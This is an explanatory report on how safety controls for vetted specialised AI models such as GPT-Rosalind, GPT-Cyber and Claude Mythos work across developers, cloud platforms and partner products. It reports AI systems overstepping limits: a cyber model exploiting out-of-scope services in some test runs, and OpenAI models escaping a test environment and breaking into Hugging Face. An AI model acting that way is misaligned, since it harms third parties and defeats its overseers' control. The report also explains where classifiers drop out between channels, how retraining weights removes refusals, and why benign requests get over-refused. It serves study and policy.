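# Safety controls for specialised AI models supplied through partners and cloud platforms

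## What is a specialised AI model, and how does it reach its users?

A specialised AI model is one that its makers have trained, tuned or configured for work in one field, such as biology, cybersecurity or medicine. Most of the prominent ones are built from a general model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude, and many refuse fewer requests in their field than the general model does. That is partly why biologists and security engineers want them, and it is also why developers, the companies that train them, rarely sell them to everyone. Instead, developers use trusted access, which means that an organisation has to pass a vetting process before it gets a more capable or less restricted model than the public has.

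An organisation that passes may never use the developer's own service. It may reach the model through a cloud platform that offers models from several developers, such as Amazon Bedrock, Google's Agent Platform or Microsoft Foundry, or inside a product that another company has built. Some safety measures work only if a company knows who is sending requests or can read them, and that company is not always the one that trained the model.

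### Three ways of making one

A developer can specialise a general model by training it further on one field, as OpenAI did with GPT-Rosalind for biology and drug discovery. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), the company offered the model to vetted enterprise customers in the United States in April and extended the offer to eligible organisations worldwide in September. The extra training gives the model a modest lead on OpenAI's own tests. *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* reports that an updated version scored 27.5% in medicinal chemistry, against 25.1% for the general GPT-5.5, and 63.2% against 55.8% on questions about practical laboratory work.

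GPT-5.6-Cyber is the equivalent for computer security. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), published in August, the company made it by training its general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to be better at finding unknown software flaws and to refuse less. GPT-5.6 Sol still scored higher on a test of finding flaws and reporting them, apparently because the specialised model sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports. A newer model in the same line, GPT-6 Cyber, already appears in the benchmark table in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

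Other specialised models involve no extra training. In June 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, launched Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of vetted organisations. Both are the same underlying model. When a request to Fable 5 touches on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, automated filters can divert it to a weaker model. For Mythos 5, Anthropic switches off some of those filters, and which ones depends on the customer. Under the June plan, security teams would get the model without the cybersecurity filters, while selected biologists would get it without the biology and chemistry filters but with the cybersecurity filters still running. OpenAI similarly lets vetted organisations use its mainline models for legitimate life-science work, and it directs those who need its most capable biology model to GPT-Rosalind.

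Developers can also specialise a model from the start by training it on one field's data. A protein language model learns from sequences of amino acids much as a chatbot learns from sentences, and genome models do the same with DNA. Park, writing for the trade outlet Forkast, describes two genome models from Stanford and the Arc Institute, Evo 1 and Evo 2, whose makers showed in August 2026 that the models could design working viral genomes. The input to such a model may be a string of letters with no stated purpose, which gives little basis for refusing a request, so controlling who gets the tool matters more. Carter and Butchello (2026) address that problem in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, written for NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats.

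Narrow models are no longer always the strongest in their own field. Anthropic tested its models on predicting how a genetic change affects the assembly of a virus shell used to deliver gene therapies. The Mythos-class models beat dedicated protein language models, even though Anthropic had not trained them for the task. An access policy that covered only biological tools, or only chatbots, would miss some of the models with this capability.

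In medicine and national security, a specialised product is often a general model with specialised tools or hosting around it. According to Neowin, Claude for Life Sciences is a general model with a library of ready-made prompts for tasks such as drafting protocols and regulatory documents. Some drug companies reported that it greatly shortened their clinical paperwork. For American government work, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, runs general models in an isolated region on US soil that US citizens operate. The isolation controls where the data goes and who can access the machines, but doesn't change what the model will answer.

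### Dual use, and what happens when refusals go

Developers restrict these models because the work is dual use, meaning that the same knowledge can serve a good or bad purpose. For example, a hospital might ask a model to look for weaknesses in its own appointment software so that its engineers can repair them. An intruder could use the same findings to break in, and might word the request identically.

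A developer that cannot tell such users apart has to treat them alike, mainly through refusal training and safety classifiers. Refusal training makes the model decline certain requests. A safety classifier is a separate automated system that scans requests or answers and flags, blocks or reroutes the dangerous ones. The filters on Fable 5 are classifiers. Both methods interfere with legitimate work. At launch, Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers so broadly that they diverted most biology and chemistry requests. Two months later, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a revision that cut biology-related diversions by about 85% in the company's tests, and promised far fewer interruptions for people asking about symptoms or lab results. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that security staff had the same problem with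 several developers' models.

OpenAI's August figures allow the two layers to be examined separately. The company compiled a set of requests for advanced security work and counted how often each model carried them out.

| Model and access | Outer safeguards | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | On | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, for approved defenders ("Daybreak Blue") | Removed | 2.0% |
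| GPT-5.5-Cyber, the earlier specialised model | Reduced for approved users | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, for approved specialists ("Daybreak Red") | Reduced for approved users | 95.0% |

Removing the outer safeguards barely changed the results, because the model's own training was enough to stop nearly all of these requests, but retraining the model changed the results almost completely. OpenAI chose requests far removed from ordinary defensive work, so the figures are weak evidence of how much Daybreak Blue helps with that work, where the outer safeguards may well have been the main obstacle. The test also counts responses, which may be wrong.

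A model that answers 95% of such requests will also answer them for an impostor, so other controls have to keep impostors out or detect what they are doing. OpenAI lists identity checks, account security, monitoring, limits on approved uses and legal attestations, and from September 2026 it required individual account holders in the programme to use hardware security keys. It also advises customers to run the model in a closed environment, away from sensitive systems and the open internet, partly because a less restricted model that acts by itself could be misaligned and do damage that nobody requested. Refusal training works without the customer's help, but most of the controls that replace it require someone to know who the user is, inspect the traffic or control the environment where the model runs.

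### The parties, and one request by each route

Up to five parties are involved in supplying and using a specialised AI model. The developer trains the model. A cloud platform may offer it alongside other developers' models. A partner may build it into a product or service, or resell access to it. The customer is the organisation that uses the model or the product, and its staff are the users. The customer can get the model in four ways, called channels: directly from the developer, through a cloud platform, inside a partner's product, or as files that the customer runs itself.

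A university biochemist who wants to know why a protein clumps when warmed can ask GPT-Rosalind through ChatGPT if her university has passed OpenAI's vetting. Her question goes to a service that OpenAI operates, where the model generates the answer. OpenAI's systems handle the text in readable form. Because OpenAI has checked the university and the university must restrict access to approved staff, together they can trace the question to a person. There are few other ways to reach the model. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* lists ChatGPT, the company's Codex workspace and, with separate approval, its programming interface, and rules out Amazon Bedrock. OpenAI's general models are not limited in this way. Amazon (2026) announced in July that the GPT-5.6 family was available on Bedrock and ran on Bedrock's own systems.

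A user's question can be read later only if the developer or platform stores it. Under zero data retention, neither keeps prompts and answers once the request has been processed; Verdict describes such an option for Claude on Microsoft's platform. This protects confidential research but leaves investigators no text to review. For Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic keeps traffic for 30 days by default to look for misuse, with exceptions for some customers.

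Through a cloud platform, the biochemist may see the same chat window, because the university has built one on top of its cloud account. The platform identifies the account and the credentials sent with the request, but only the university's login system needs to link those credentials to her. Anthropic adds its own check for restricted cybersecurity access. Under the October 2026 version of its *Cyber Verification Program*, a customer proves that it controls its Amazon, Google or Microsoft cloud account and links that account to an identity Anthropic has verified. Anthropic then knows which organisation the customer is even where it does not run the machines, though it is harder to tell from the outside who does run them.

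### Two kinds of hosting behind one storefront

A platform can run a developer's model itself or sell access to a model that the developer runs. Amazon does both with Claude. According to AWS, as of May 2026 Amazon operated Claude on Bedrock and was the only data processor, meaning the only company that handled the text on the customer's behalf. Anthropic operated a second offering, Claude Platform on AWS, which customers reach through the same Amazon account. Amazon warns that its usual security certifications do not cover the second offering and that customers must make their own checks. Google Cloud had the same split in November 2026 and labelled the two versions "Google managed" and "Anthropic managed".

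| Offering | Who operates the model | What the platform contributes | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | Amazon | Machines, sign-in, all data processing | May 2026 |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Sign-in and a share of the data processing | May 2026 |
| Claude on Google Cloud, Google managed | Google | Machines, sign-in, billing, data processing | November 2026 |
| Claude on Google Cloud, Anthropic managed | Anthropic | Sign-in and billing | November 2026 |
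| Claude in Microsoft Foundry, hosted on Azure | Anthropic | Machines, sign-in, billing | November 2026 |
| Claude in Microsoft Foundry, hosted on Anthropic | Anthropic | Sign-in and billing | November 2026 |

Microsoft's arrangement changed during 2026, so older descriptions of it are now misleading. In April, Anthropic ran the Claude models offered through Microsoft's Foundry on its own infrastructure, while Microsoft handled identity and billing. That month Meyer (2026), in *Clarification Need*, asked on Microsoft's support forum what Anthropic kept when customers used Claude this way. A Microsoft moderator replied that no public document set out how long Anthropic kept the text, and that customers should not assume it kept none. By late November, Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* described two options, with Anthropic operating the model under both. Under "Hosted on Azure", Anthropic's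 service runs on machines in Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and stores any text it retains there, including text its safety systems have flagged for Anthropic staff to review. Classifier scores, identifiers and billing data still go to Anthropic's systems outside Azure. This option covers only some Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models, so customers using Mythos or Fable through Foundry send their text to Anthropic's infrastructure.

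Some customers care about which company processes their data as well as where the model runs. In July, InfoQ (2026) quoted a practitioner whose client, a large Dutch bank, would not allow the use of Claude through Foundry because Anthropic remained the data processor even when Azure hosted the model.

With ordinary models, a customer that wants to keep its text from the developer can choose a version that the platform runs. Amazon has long sold Bedrock on this basis, and the British Ministry of Justice's *Amazon Bedrock* guidance repeats Amazon's assurance that it does not share data with model providers. With the most capable models, the developer can receive the text even when the platform runs the model. According to AWS's *Claude Mythos 5*, a customer must opt in to sharing its data with the provider, Anthropic, to use Mythos 5 on Bedrock. Google's customers must likewise turn on data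 sharing with Anthropic before they can use the October cybersecurity programme on the Google-managed version.

In June, InfoQ (2026) quoted cloud security researcher Chris Farris on the same requirement for Fable 5. He argued that Bedrock's whole value had been its neutral position between companies and model providers. The counterargument is that Anthropic keeps the text for a limited time to catch misuse and does not train new models on it. This addresses concerns about training data, but it does not help a hospital or bank whose rules forbid another company from holding the text at all.

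### Inside a partner's product, or on the customer's own machines

The biochemist may use an AI model without knowing it, through a partner's research application that passes her question on. Veeva AI, one of the products in Anthropic's *Claude for Life Science Teams*, combines Claude with the software and data of Veeva, a supplier to the life-sciences industry. In a product like this, the partner typically holds her login, adds its own instructions and data to her question, and sends the result to the developer or a cloud platform under the partner's account. Subject to their contracts, both the partner and whoever runs the model can read the exchange. But the developer may see only requests from one business customer and be unable to tell which came from her. Anthropic's October programme partly addresses this by letting platforms that support it issue a link that ties a user's profile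 to a verified Anthropic account.

Partners can also limit what reaches the user. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (August 2026) argued that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user has direct access to a model and can steer it. In the security products Anthropic was planning with partners, Mythos 5 would run in the background on a fixed task, and the user would receive only the finished item, such as a list of suggested repairs. The partner's interface would then prevent some of the misuse that refusals prevent elsewhere, but how well it did so would depend on how well the partner had built it.

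A customer can also obtain the weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model, and run them on its own machines. If the university does this, the biochemist's question stays on its computers. The university knows who she is, and only it can read the exchange. No classifier screens the exchange unless the university installs one, and anyone who holds the weights can retrain the model to refuse less.

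## Which safeguards travel with the model, and which depend on the channel?

A university that runs a model from its own copy of the weights gets only the safeguards the developer trained into them. When a customer switches from the developer's own service to a cloud platform or a partner's product, the trained-in safeguards also carry over, but some company on the new route has to operate the rest.

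Developers rarely rely on one safeguard. *GPT-5.6*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's list of safeguards for that model family: protections trained into the model, real-time checks on its answers, account signals, different access for different users, monitoring and enforcement. OpenAI added that the exact combination varies between models. It can also vary between channels, because different companies control different safeguards.

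### The layers, from the training data outwards

| Layer | Who can change it | Who can switch it off | After a change of channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer, by training again | Nobody during use, though anyone with the weights can train in missing material | Stays |
| Refusal training | The developer, or anyone with the weights | The same | Stays, unless the developer sets the limits when it runs the model |
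| Safety classifiers | Usually the developer | The developer, or whoever operates the model | Stays only if the new operator runs them |
| Platform filters | The platform builds them and the customer usually sets the rules | Usually the customer | Lost, since each platform has its own |
| Account controls | The developer or platform that grants access | The same | Usually replaced by a new approval |
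| Customer controls | The customer | The customer | Stays only if the customer rebuilds them |

A model that has learned little about a dangerous subject tends to be worse at it, and customers cannot change that with a setting. For example, OpenAI gave GPT-Rosalind-5.5, its June 2026 biology model, extra life-science training, but none aimed at virology or making biological threats. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), the model matched or beat the general GPT-5.5 on every biological risk test except one on troubleshooting virology experiments. Leaving out virology training had a limited effect because the model had already learned a good deal of virology as GPT-5.5.

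Refusal training is also part of the model's weights, so it stays with the model on any channel. Amazon runs the GPT-5.6 models on Bedrock's own systems, so any safeguard that OpenAI operates separately from the model needs some arrangement between the two companies. In OpenAI's August test, GPT-5.6 Sol declined nearly all advanced security requests even without its outer safeguards, so a channel without them would probably be almost as strict as OpenAI's own for that kind of request.

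The developer can still change refusals remotely by replacing the model. OpenAI's *Daybreak Red* describes a general name that customers with the highest level of cybersecurity access can use to request the model. OpenAI decides which model that name points to, and in September 2026 it was GPT-5.6-Cyber. Software that uses the general name may therefore start getting different refusals even if the customer has changed nothing.

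Safety classifiers are easier to adjust because they run separately from the model. In August, Anthropic revised the biology filters on Claude Fable 5 without changing the model. But a copy of the model does not include the classifiers, so a platform that operates the model has to run them itself or send the text to someone who does.

Platform filters are screening services that cloud platforms offer alongside their models, such as Amazon's Guardrails, Google's Model Armor and the content filters in Microsoft's Foundry. The customer typically sets the rules, for example to keep a hospital's chatbot from repeating patients' details. The filters therefore help protect a customer from mistakes in its own application, but they do much less to protect the public from the customer, who can often loosen the rules or leave the filter off.

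A platform filter may also not work with a restricted model. When AWS (2026) announced Fable 5 in June, it named Guardrails among the features that customers get by using the model through Bedrock. Claude Mythos 5, the restricted counterpart, is a preview that accepts requests in only one format, and the only Bedrock feature AWS lists in its documentation for the model is prompt caching. AWS does not state there whether Guardrails can screen the model's traffic. A customer could instead filter requests and answers in its own software, but that works only as long as its engineers leave the filter in place. Customers of Google and Microsoft should also check that a filter covers the exact model they have been given.

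Account controls do not carry over easily between channels because approval belongs to an account. OpenAI treats an organisation's ChatGPT workspace and its API account separately, so approval to use GPT-Rosalind in one does not extend to the other. Some account controls also restrict where requests can come from. API requests to GPT-6 Cyber must come from approved networks by default, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. Someone with a stolen API key would then also need access to one of those networks.

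The customer's own controls are the easiest to get wrong. For GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI tells administrators of enterprise workspaces to leave the model off for ordinary members and turn it on through a special role for approved users. But if any role grants a user access, the user has it even when another role is set to "off", so a forgotten role can leave the model open to someone who should have lost access.

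A developer that wants to give vetted customers a more useful model can make the model itself refuse less, loosen the automated blocking around it, or do both.

| Restricted offering | Refusals inside the model | Automated blocking around it | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | Loosened for biology, kept for weapons | None in real time | June 2026 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Same model as Fable 5 | Some of Fable 5's classifiers off | June 2026 |
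| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | Unchanged | Cybersecurity safeguards off | August 2026 |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber with Daybreak Red | Loosened | Reduced | August 2026 |
| GPT-6 Cyber with Daybreak Red | Loosened | On for high-risk requests | November 2026 |

### GPT-Rosalind relies mainly on vetting

OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 not to refuse sophisticated biology questions. It also chose not to run the automated monitors that block unsafe answers in real time on its widely available models. Its main safeguard is control over who gets the model.

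The June system card describes four components:

- **Access.** OpenAI checks that an applicant has a legitimate mission, a credible use for the model, proper governance of its research and the ability to control who uses it.
- **Limits inside the model.** GPT-Rosalind-5.5 still refuses malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. It also keeps GPT-5.5's refusals on clearly harmful hacking.
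- **Monitoring and enforcement.** OpenAI looks for signs of abuse and can demand changes, narrow a customer's access or withdraw it.
- **Contract terms.** Customers must maintain strong sign-in and administrator controls, and remove users who no longer need the model.

OpenAI still uses safety classifiers in this design as one signal of possible misuse, along with account information, customer reports and, in some cases, specialist review. A classifier can prompt an investigation, but the user may already have the answer by then. How much OpenAI can review depends on how the customer has deployed the model.

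OpenAI rated the model High for biological and chemical capability, one grade below Critical, under its Preparedness Framework, which grades the risk of severe harm. The rating covers what the model could help someone do, not its safeguards, which an internal advisory group approved separately. A model rated High can still be weak at some tasks. In a test of designing DNA sequences, this one did significantly worse than a simple, freely available tool.

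Of the four components, only the limits inside the model would automatically carry over to another company's platform. That may be why OpenAI restricts distribution so tightly. It has left GPT-Rosalind off Bedrock and does not let approved organisations build it into products for outside customers. It also offers two levels of access to the 5.5 model. "Research" is for frontier biology, while "Discovery" is for everyday scientific work and comes with different biological safeguards and stricter monitoring.

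OpenAI released the successor on 30 October 2026 as GPT-Rosalind-6, though the company's help pages call it GPT-6 Rosalind Research. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), it has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's main general model at the time, with no additional training. OpenAI changed only what the model will answer and who may use it.

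GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of a set of multiple-choice questions about biological risks. The general model, GPT-6 Astra, refused 29.2%, and GPT-Rosalind-6's predecessor, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, refused 1.8%.

Since the weights are identical, the difference presumably comes from how OpenAI runs the model, such as the instructions or settings it attaches. Another operator would have to reproduce that setup. If the model is as strict as Astra by default, losing the setup would make it more cautious. This is much safer than losing a classifier, which makes a system less cautious.

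The results also show that refusals can hide a model's capability. GPT-Rosalind-6 answered 78.3% of the questions correctly and GPT-6 Astra only 63.3%, although they are the same network. To correct for refusals, OpenAI also calculates a score that counts each one as a correct answer. On that score, GPT-Rosalind-6 gets 85.0%, above the 80% that the company treats as a sign of High capability. Scoring only the public version's answers would understate the restricted version's capability.

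GPT-Rosalind-6 kept the High rating for biology, but OpenAI treats it as Critical for cybersecurity because Astra is rated Critical. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 had been no better at hacking than GPT-5.5. A biology laboratory that passes vetting now receives a model with OpenAI's highest rating for cybersecurity, a field in which the laboratory may have no expertise. The cybersecurity safeguards on a biology product therefore matter much more than they did in June.

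The June statement about real-time blocking should not be applied to the new model. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) has a section on "system safeguards" as well as model behaviour, whereas the earlier card dealt with limits inside the model.

### Claude Fable and Claude Mythos differ in their classifiers

Because Mythos 5 is Fable 5 with fewer classifiers, Anthropic can train and test one model, give each group of customers a different set of classifiers, and correct an overly strict classifier without changing the model. But this also means that the difference between the public Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 is outside the weights. If a channel failed to run the classifiers, its Fable 5 customers would have something close to Mythos 5. GPT-5.6 Sol is less exposed to this problem in cybersecurity, because the model itself refuses most advanced requests.

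It therefore matters who operates the classifiers. On Bedrock, Amazon runs the model, so Amazon and Anthropic need some way to apply Anthropic's classifiers to the traffic. In its announcement, AWS promises strong safeguards for Fable 5 but does not distinguish between Bedrock and the version that Anthropic operates, or explain how the safeguards work on each.

The fallback is harder to reproduce than a simple refusal. When a classifier diverts a Fable 5 request to a weaker model, the channel needs both that second model and a way to pass the request to it. A platform could do this automatically, or it could return a refusal and leave the customer's software to try another model. AWS did not specify in its announcement which happens on Bedrock.

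If a service automatically falls back to a weaker model, a researcher might not realise that this model wrote part of an analysis unless the service labels the answer. If the service refuses instead, a job that has been running for hours might stop. An application built for one behaviour may handle the other badly, so before moving between clouds, a customer should send the same legitimate borderline questions through both and compare which model answers, what notice the user gets and what appears in the logs.

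### What Daybreak's completion rates measure

The completion rates that OpenAI published in August for Daybreak, its programme for vetted security staff, measure how permissive each model is. GPT-5.6 Sol scored low mainly because it declines most requests that openly ask for this kind of security work, though it can do much of it. On a hard test of turning a browser flaw into a full attack, OpenAI found that Sol with Blue access did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber under the standard step limit.

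A later test showed the same pattern. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of a set of tasks that involved attacking software remotely, while GPT-6 Astra with Blue access refused all of them.

A completion rate does not show who is asking or why. A model that did anything for anyone would score close to 100%, and so would an ideal model used by an honest tester. Judging safety also requires knowing how often the system helps people it should turn away, and how often the model does something nobody authorised.

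OpenAI tested its models for unauthorised actions by giving them a hacking task in which they could also exploit a service outside the permitted scope. GPT-5.6-Cyber did so in 5.51% of runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07%, according to OpenAI figures reported by IBTimes Australia. When OpenAI added the safety instructions meant for real deployments, GPT-6 Cyber stayed within scope every time, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). So a model can be very permissive and also very good at staying within bounds. However, the test assumes that an honest person set those bounds, so it gives no evidence of how the model would respond to a user who defines somebody else's hospital as the permitted target.

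The deployment instructions are another safeguard that depends on the channel, because whoever builds the service has to include them. A partner that writes its own instructions might leave them out. Omitting them seems to make little difference for GPT-6 Cyber, but it could matter more for a model that oversteps as often as GPT-5.6-Cyber did.

### How well the filters hold, and what they block by mistake

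The best outside evidence on biology comes from SecureBio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics. Its BioTIER test has 542 prompts written by specialists and sorted into three groups: the most dangerous topics, which SecureBio thinks developers should restrict; risky topics that verified researchers should be able to discuss; and benign or borderline biology that should be open to everyone. Each model gets one score for refusing hazardous prompts and another for answering benign ones, so a model that refuses everything or answers everything will do badly on one of them.

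SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports repeated runs of the test between 6 October and 5 November on models from ten developers. Most scores barely changed, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the benign prompts to about 57% in early November. It still failed to answer more than four in ten, which is a lot of lost help, although the benign prompts include questions close to the boundary and the model probably refuses a smaller share of questions about ordinary laboratory work.

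The speed of the change suggests that Anthropic adjusted a filter, since retraining a model under the same name would take more work. The scores alone cannot prove this. SecureBio had earlier found that the same model could respond differently to the same prompts on different days. A hospital or laboratory that tests a model only once before signing a contract may therefore be using a noticeably different service a few months later.

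Trained refusals can also weaken from one model version to the next. When OpenAI released its GPT-6.2 models in November, it reported that they had become less resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to trick a model into ignoring its limits. OpenAI then adjusted the models' refusals for high-risk requests, and thezvi judged in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that this had partly mitigated the problem. In September, by contrast, OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones.

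None of these figures measures how well a filter would withstand a patient attacker. The prompts in a fixed list ask their questions more or less plainly, while an attacker can reword a request, split it into innocent-looking parts or hide its purpose. A high score on hazardous prompts is therefore only weak evidence that a filter is strong, although a low score is clear evidence of a problem.

Testing the same model through different channels would also be useful. Someone could send SecureBio's prompts to Fable 5 through Anthropic, Bedrock, Google Cloud and Foundry on the same day. Large differences between the results would show which safeguards were missing from some channels, so customers would not have to infer this from product pages.

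### Should developers rely on vetting or blocking?

The case for vetting an organisation beforehand is that it gives the developer information that the text of a request does not contain, and someone to call if the traffic looks strange.

Mistaken refusals can also do harm. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models and code. In *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* (Poireault, 2026), Alex Goller of the security company Illumio said that Hugging Face's staff had been unable to use frontier models while responding to the attack, a gap he thought Daybreak Blue fixed. Other researchers want the restrictions loosened further. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* relays a TechCrunch report that some of them feel Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage,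 because attackers can use open-weight models without guardrails.

That argument is strongest where attackers have a comparable model. It is weaker for GPT-6 Cyber, which wrote working exploits for 948 Linux flaws, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol using the same testing system. If the restricted model is far ahead of the freely available ones, an impostor who gets access gains a great deal.

Vetting also fails in ways that blocking does not. After a developer approves an organisation, a member of staff can turn malicious or a thief can steal a login. Monitoring may catch either of them, but perhaps only after the model has given a dangerous answer, which the developer cannot take back by cancelling the account. This hardly matters for questions about ordinary protein chemistry, but it is a serious problem for the few answers that would substantially help someone make a weapon.

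A background check on the user also does little to stop a model from overstepping on its own. GPT-5.6-Cyber left its permitted scope in about one run in eighteen when run without deployment instructions, and the customer's honesty would not have reduced that risk. Goller argued that the customer's own infrastructure has to limit what an agent can reach.

Regulators may know less about the restricted versions than about the public ones. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, from the research organisation GovAI, finds that biological risk evaluations have mostly covered standard public releases. They have covered trusted access programmes less consistently, although these programmes can change a model's risks considerably. GovAI recommends that developers evaluate them too. The gap between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-Rosalind-6 on the biology questions supports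 that recommendation.

OpenAI vets users and still blocks some of their requests. It rated GPT-5.6-Cyber High for cybersecurity and GPT-6 Cyber Critical, and it added or strengthened several safeguards with the newer model. According to Help Net Security, these include checks that block high-risk assistance, protection against stolen credentials and monitoring for actions outside the user's authorisation. IBTimes Australia also reports limits on requests that could severely harm critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published two weeks later, explains that the company uses several layers of safeguards so that if one fails, others can prevent or limit harm.

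SecureBio's three groups of prompts suggest matching the safeguard to the type of request. Vetting users suits the middle group, where the topic is risky but a verified researcher has good reason to ask. Automated blocking suits the small group of extremely dangerous requests, because few legitimate users need answers to them and one mistake could be disastrous. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 relied on trained refusals and monitoring after the answer for these requests, which gives little protection if someone finds a jailbreak. A narrow real-time block would inconvenience few biologists, but on platforms that OpenAI does not run, the operator would have to agree to run it.

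## Who decides which organisations and people may use the model?

A member of staff can usually get access to a restricted model only after at least four decisions. The developer vets the organisation and then approves a particular product or channel for it. Someone authorised to bind the organisation accepts the terms, and an administrator there chooses which colleagues can use the model. The customer makes the last two decisions, so a developer that has vetted a hospital thoroughly may still know very little about the people there who use the model.

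| Decision | Who makes it | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting the organisation | The developer, sometimes with a government | The organisation exists and has a plausible reason to want the model | What any one employee will do with it |
| Approving a channel | The developer or cloud platform | The right account will receive the model | Who else can get into that account |
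| Accepting the terms | An owner or administrator at the customer | The organisation has made promises | Whether it will keep them |
| Admitting users | The customer's administrator | A named person has a reason to use the model | Whether that person is honest, or is the one using the login |

OpenAI reviews the mission and governance of applicants for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, and also uses business verification and compliance screening. Government bodies have a separate pathway for work such as biodefence and public-health preparedness. Business checks can expose a shell company, but they are much less effective against a malicious employee at a real company. OpenAI therefore expects customers to manage that risk and to give access only to staff who need it.

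Much of the evidence about applicants comes from the applicants themselves. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, the form for organisations that want to use its mainline models in biology, requires a verifiable identity and affiliation. It also asks applicants to confirm that they have channels for reporting misconduct, basic controls against insider threats and a named person who oversees access. Customers must report suspected unauthorised access within 24 hours. A false answer is a breach of contract, which gives OpenAI a remedy later but doesn't help it identify false answers before it grants access.

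Requiring customers to accept terms can be a weak check. In August 2026, Google Cloud required customers to accept a safety addendum once for each project before they could turn on Claude Mythos or Fable. The person accepting had to confirm that they could legally bind their organisation, but the software could check only whether their account had a certain permission, which came with the platform's administrator role. An engineer with that role could presumably accept terms that the legal department had never seen. Google suggested that organisations restrict the permission or disable the models.

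### Setting up GPT-Rosalind

Suppose the biochemist's university has an enterprise agreement with OpenAI and wants GPT-Rosalind for one protein laboratory. Under the instructions OpenAI updated around the start of November 2026, any verified member with authority to represent the university can apply, describing the research and the intended use. OpenAI then decides which tier the university qualifies for. Approval for Discovery, the everyday tier, doesn't include the higher Research tier, which requires another review.

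A verified owner or administrator then has to accept the terms, acknowledge the price and authorise activation for the correct organisation. A researcher who is neither can start the process but can't finish it.

The university needs separate API approval if the laboratory wants its own analysis software to call the model. API approval for one GPT-Rosalind model doesn't automatically cover another. Even in an enterprise workspace with Research approval, the newest model is off by default for the first two weeks, though an administrator can turn it on for approved users during that time.

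The university's workspace owner now has to give the right people access by putting them in a group and assigning that group a custom role with the Rosalind control set to On. The control stays Off in the default role. The biochemist then has both roles, and the custom role is enough to give her access.

This works because Off means only that a role does not grant access. If Off meant that a role forbade access, the default role would lock out the biochemist along with everyone else. The drawback is that a forgotten role keeps granting access, as it does for two people in this imaginary workspace:

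| User | Default role | Other role | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biochemist in the protein laboratory | Off | Protein laboratory: On | Access |
| Historian | Off | None | No access |
| Former laboratory member, still in the group | Off | Protein laboratory: On | Access by mistake |
| Software engineer from an old trial | Off | Trial project: On | Access by mistake |

OpenAI tells owners to review every role that a user holds, whether directly or through a group. It also suggests waiting up to five minutes after a change and then asking an approved user to check that the model is available. This test finds people who have been locked out by mistake, though they would probably report the problem themselves. It doesn't find people who have been let in by mistake, who have little reason to report it and may not notice. To find them, the owner could ask a few unapproved colleagues to look for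 the model in their menus, and regularly compare everyone who has access with the laboratory's list of approved people.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's equivalent for security work, the Cyber Verification Program, had a single level of access until October 2026. It now has three tiers. The highest two are mainly for red teams, groups that attack an organisation's systems with permission in order to find weaknesses. Anthropic described them as follows in early December:

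| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised test attacks | Authorised test attacks on systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Main evidence | Identity and a description of the work | Proof of an established testing team | Authority to test such systems, and a reason the lower tier is not enough |
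| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Red Team Access relies on better evidence than an applicant's self-description. A testing firm can cite an industry accreditation or public credit for finding a software flaw. Anthropic prefers sources it can check independently, and a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. Accreditations and public credits are good evidence that a team is real and competent, but weaker evidence that it will stay within what it is authorised to do. Applicants with in-house teams must confirm that someone with authority over the target systems approves each test in advance, which Anthropic would struggle to verify for every test.

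Anthropic could refuse even an honest applicant. In October, it said that it considers the risk that someone could compel an organisation to hand over its access, and whether the organisation mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. Anthropic reviews every new applicant for Specialized Access together with the US government. Members of Project Glasswing, its earlier programme for giving Mythos to selected organisations, moved into Specialized Access without a new review for current models.

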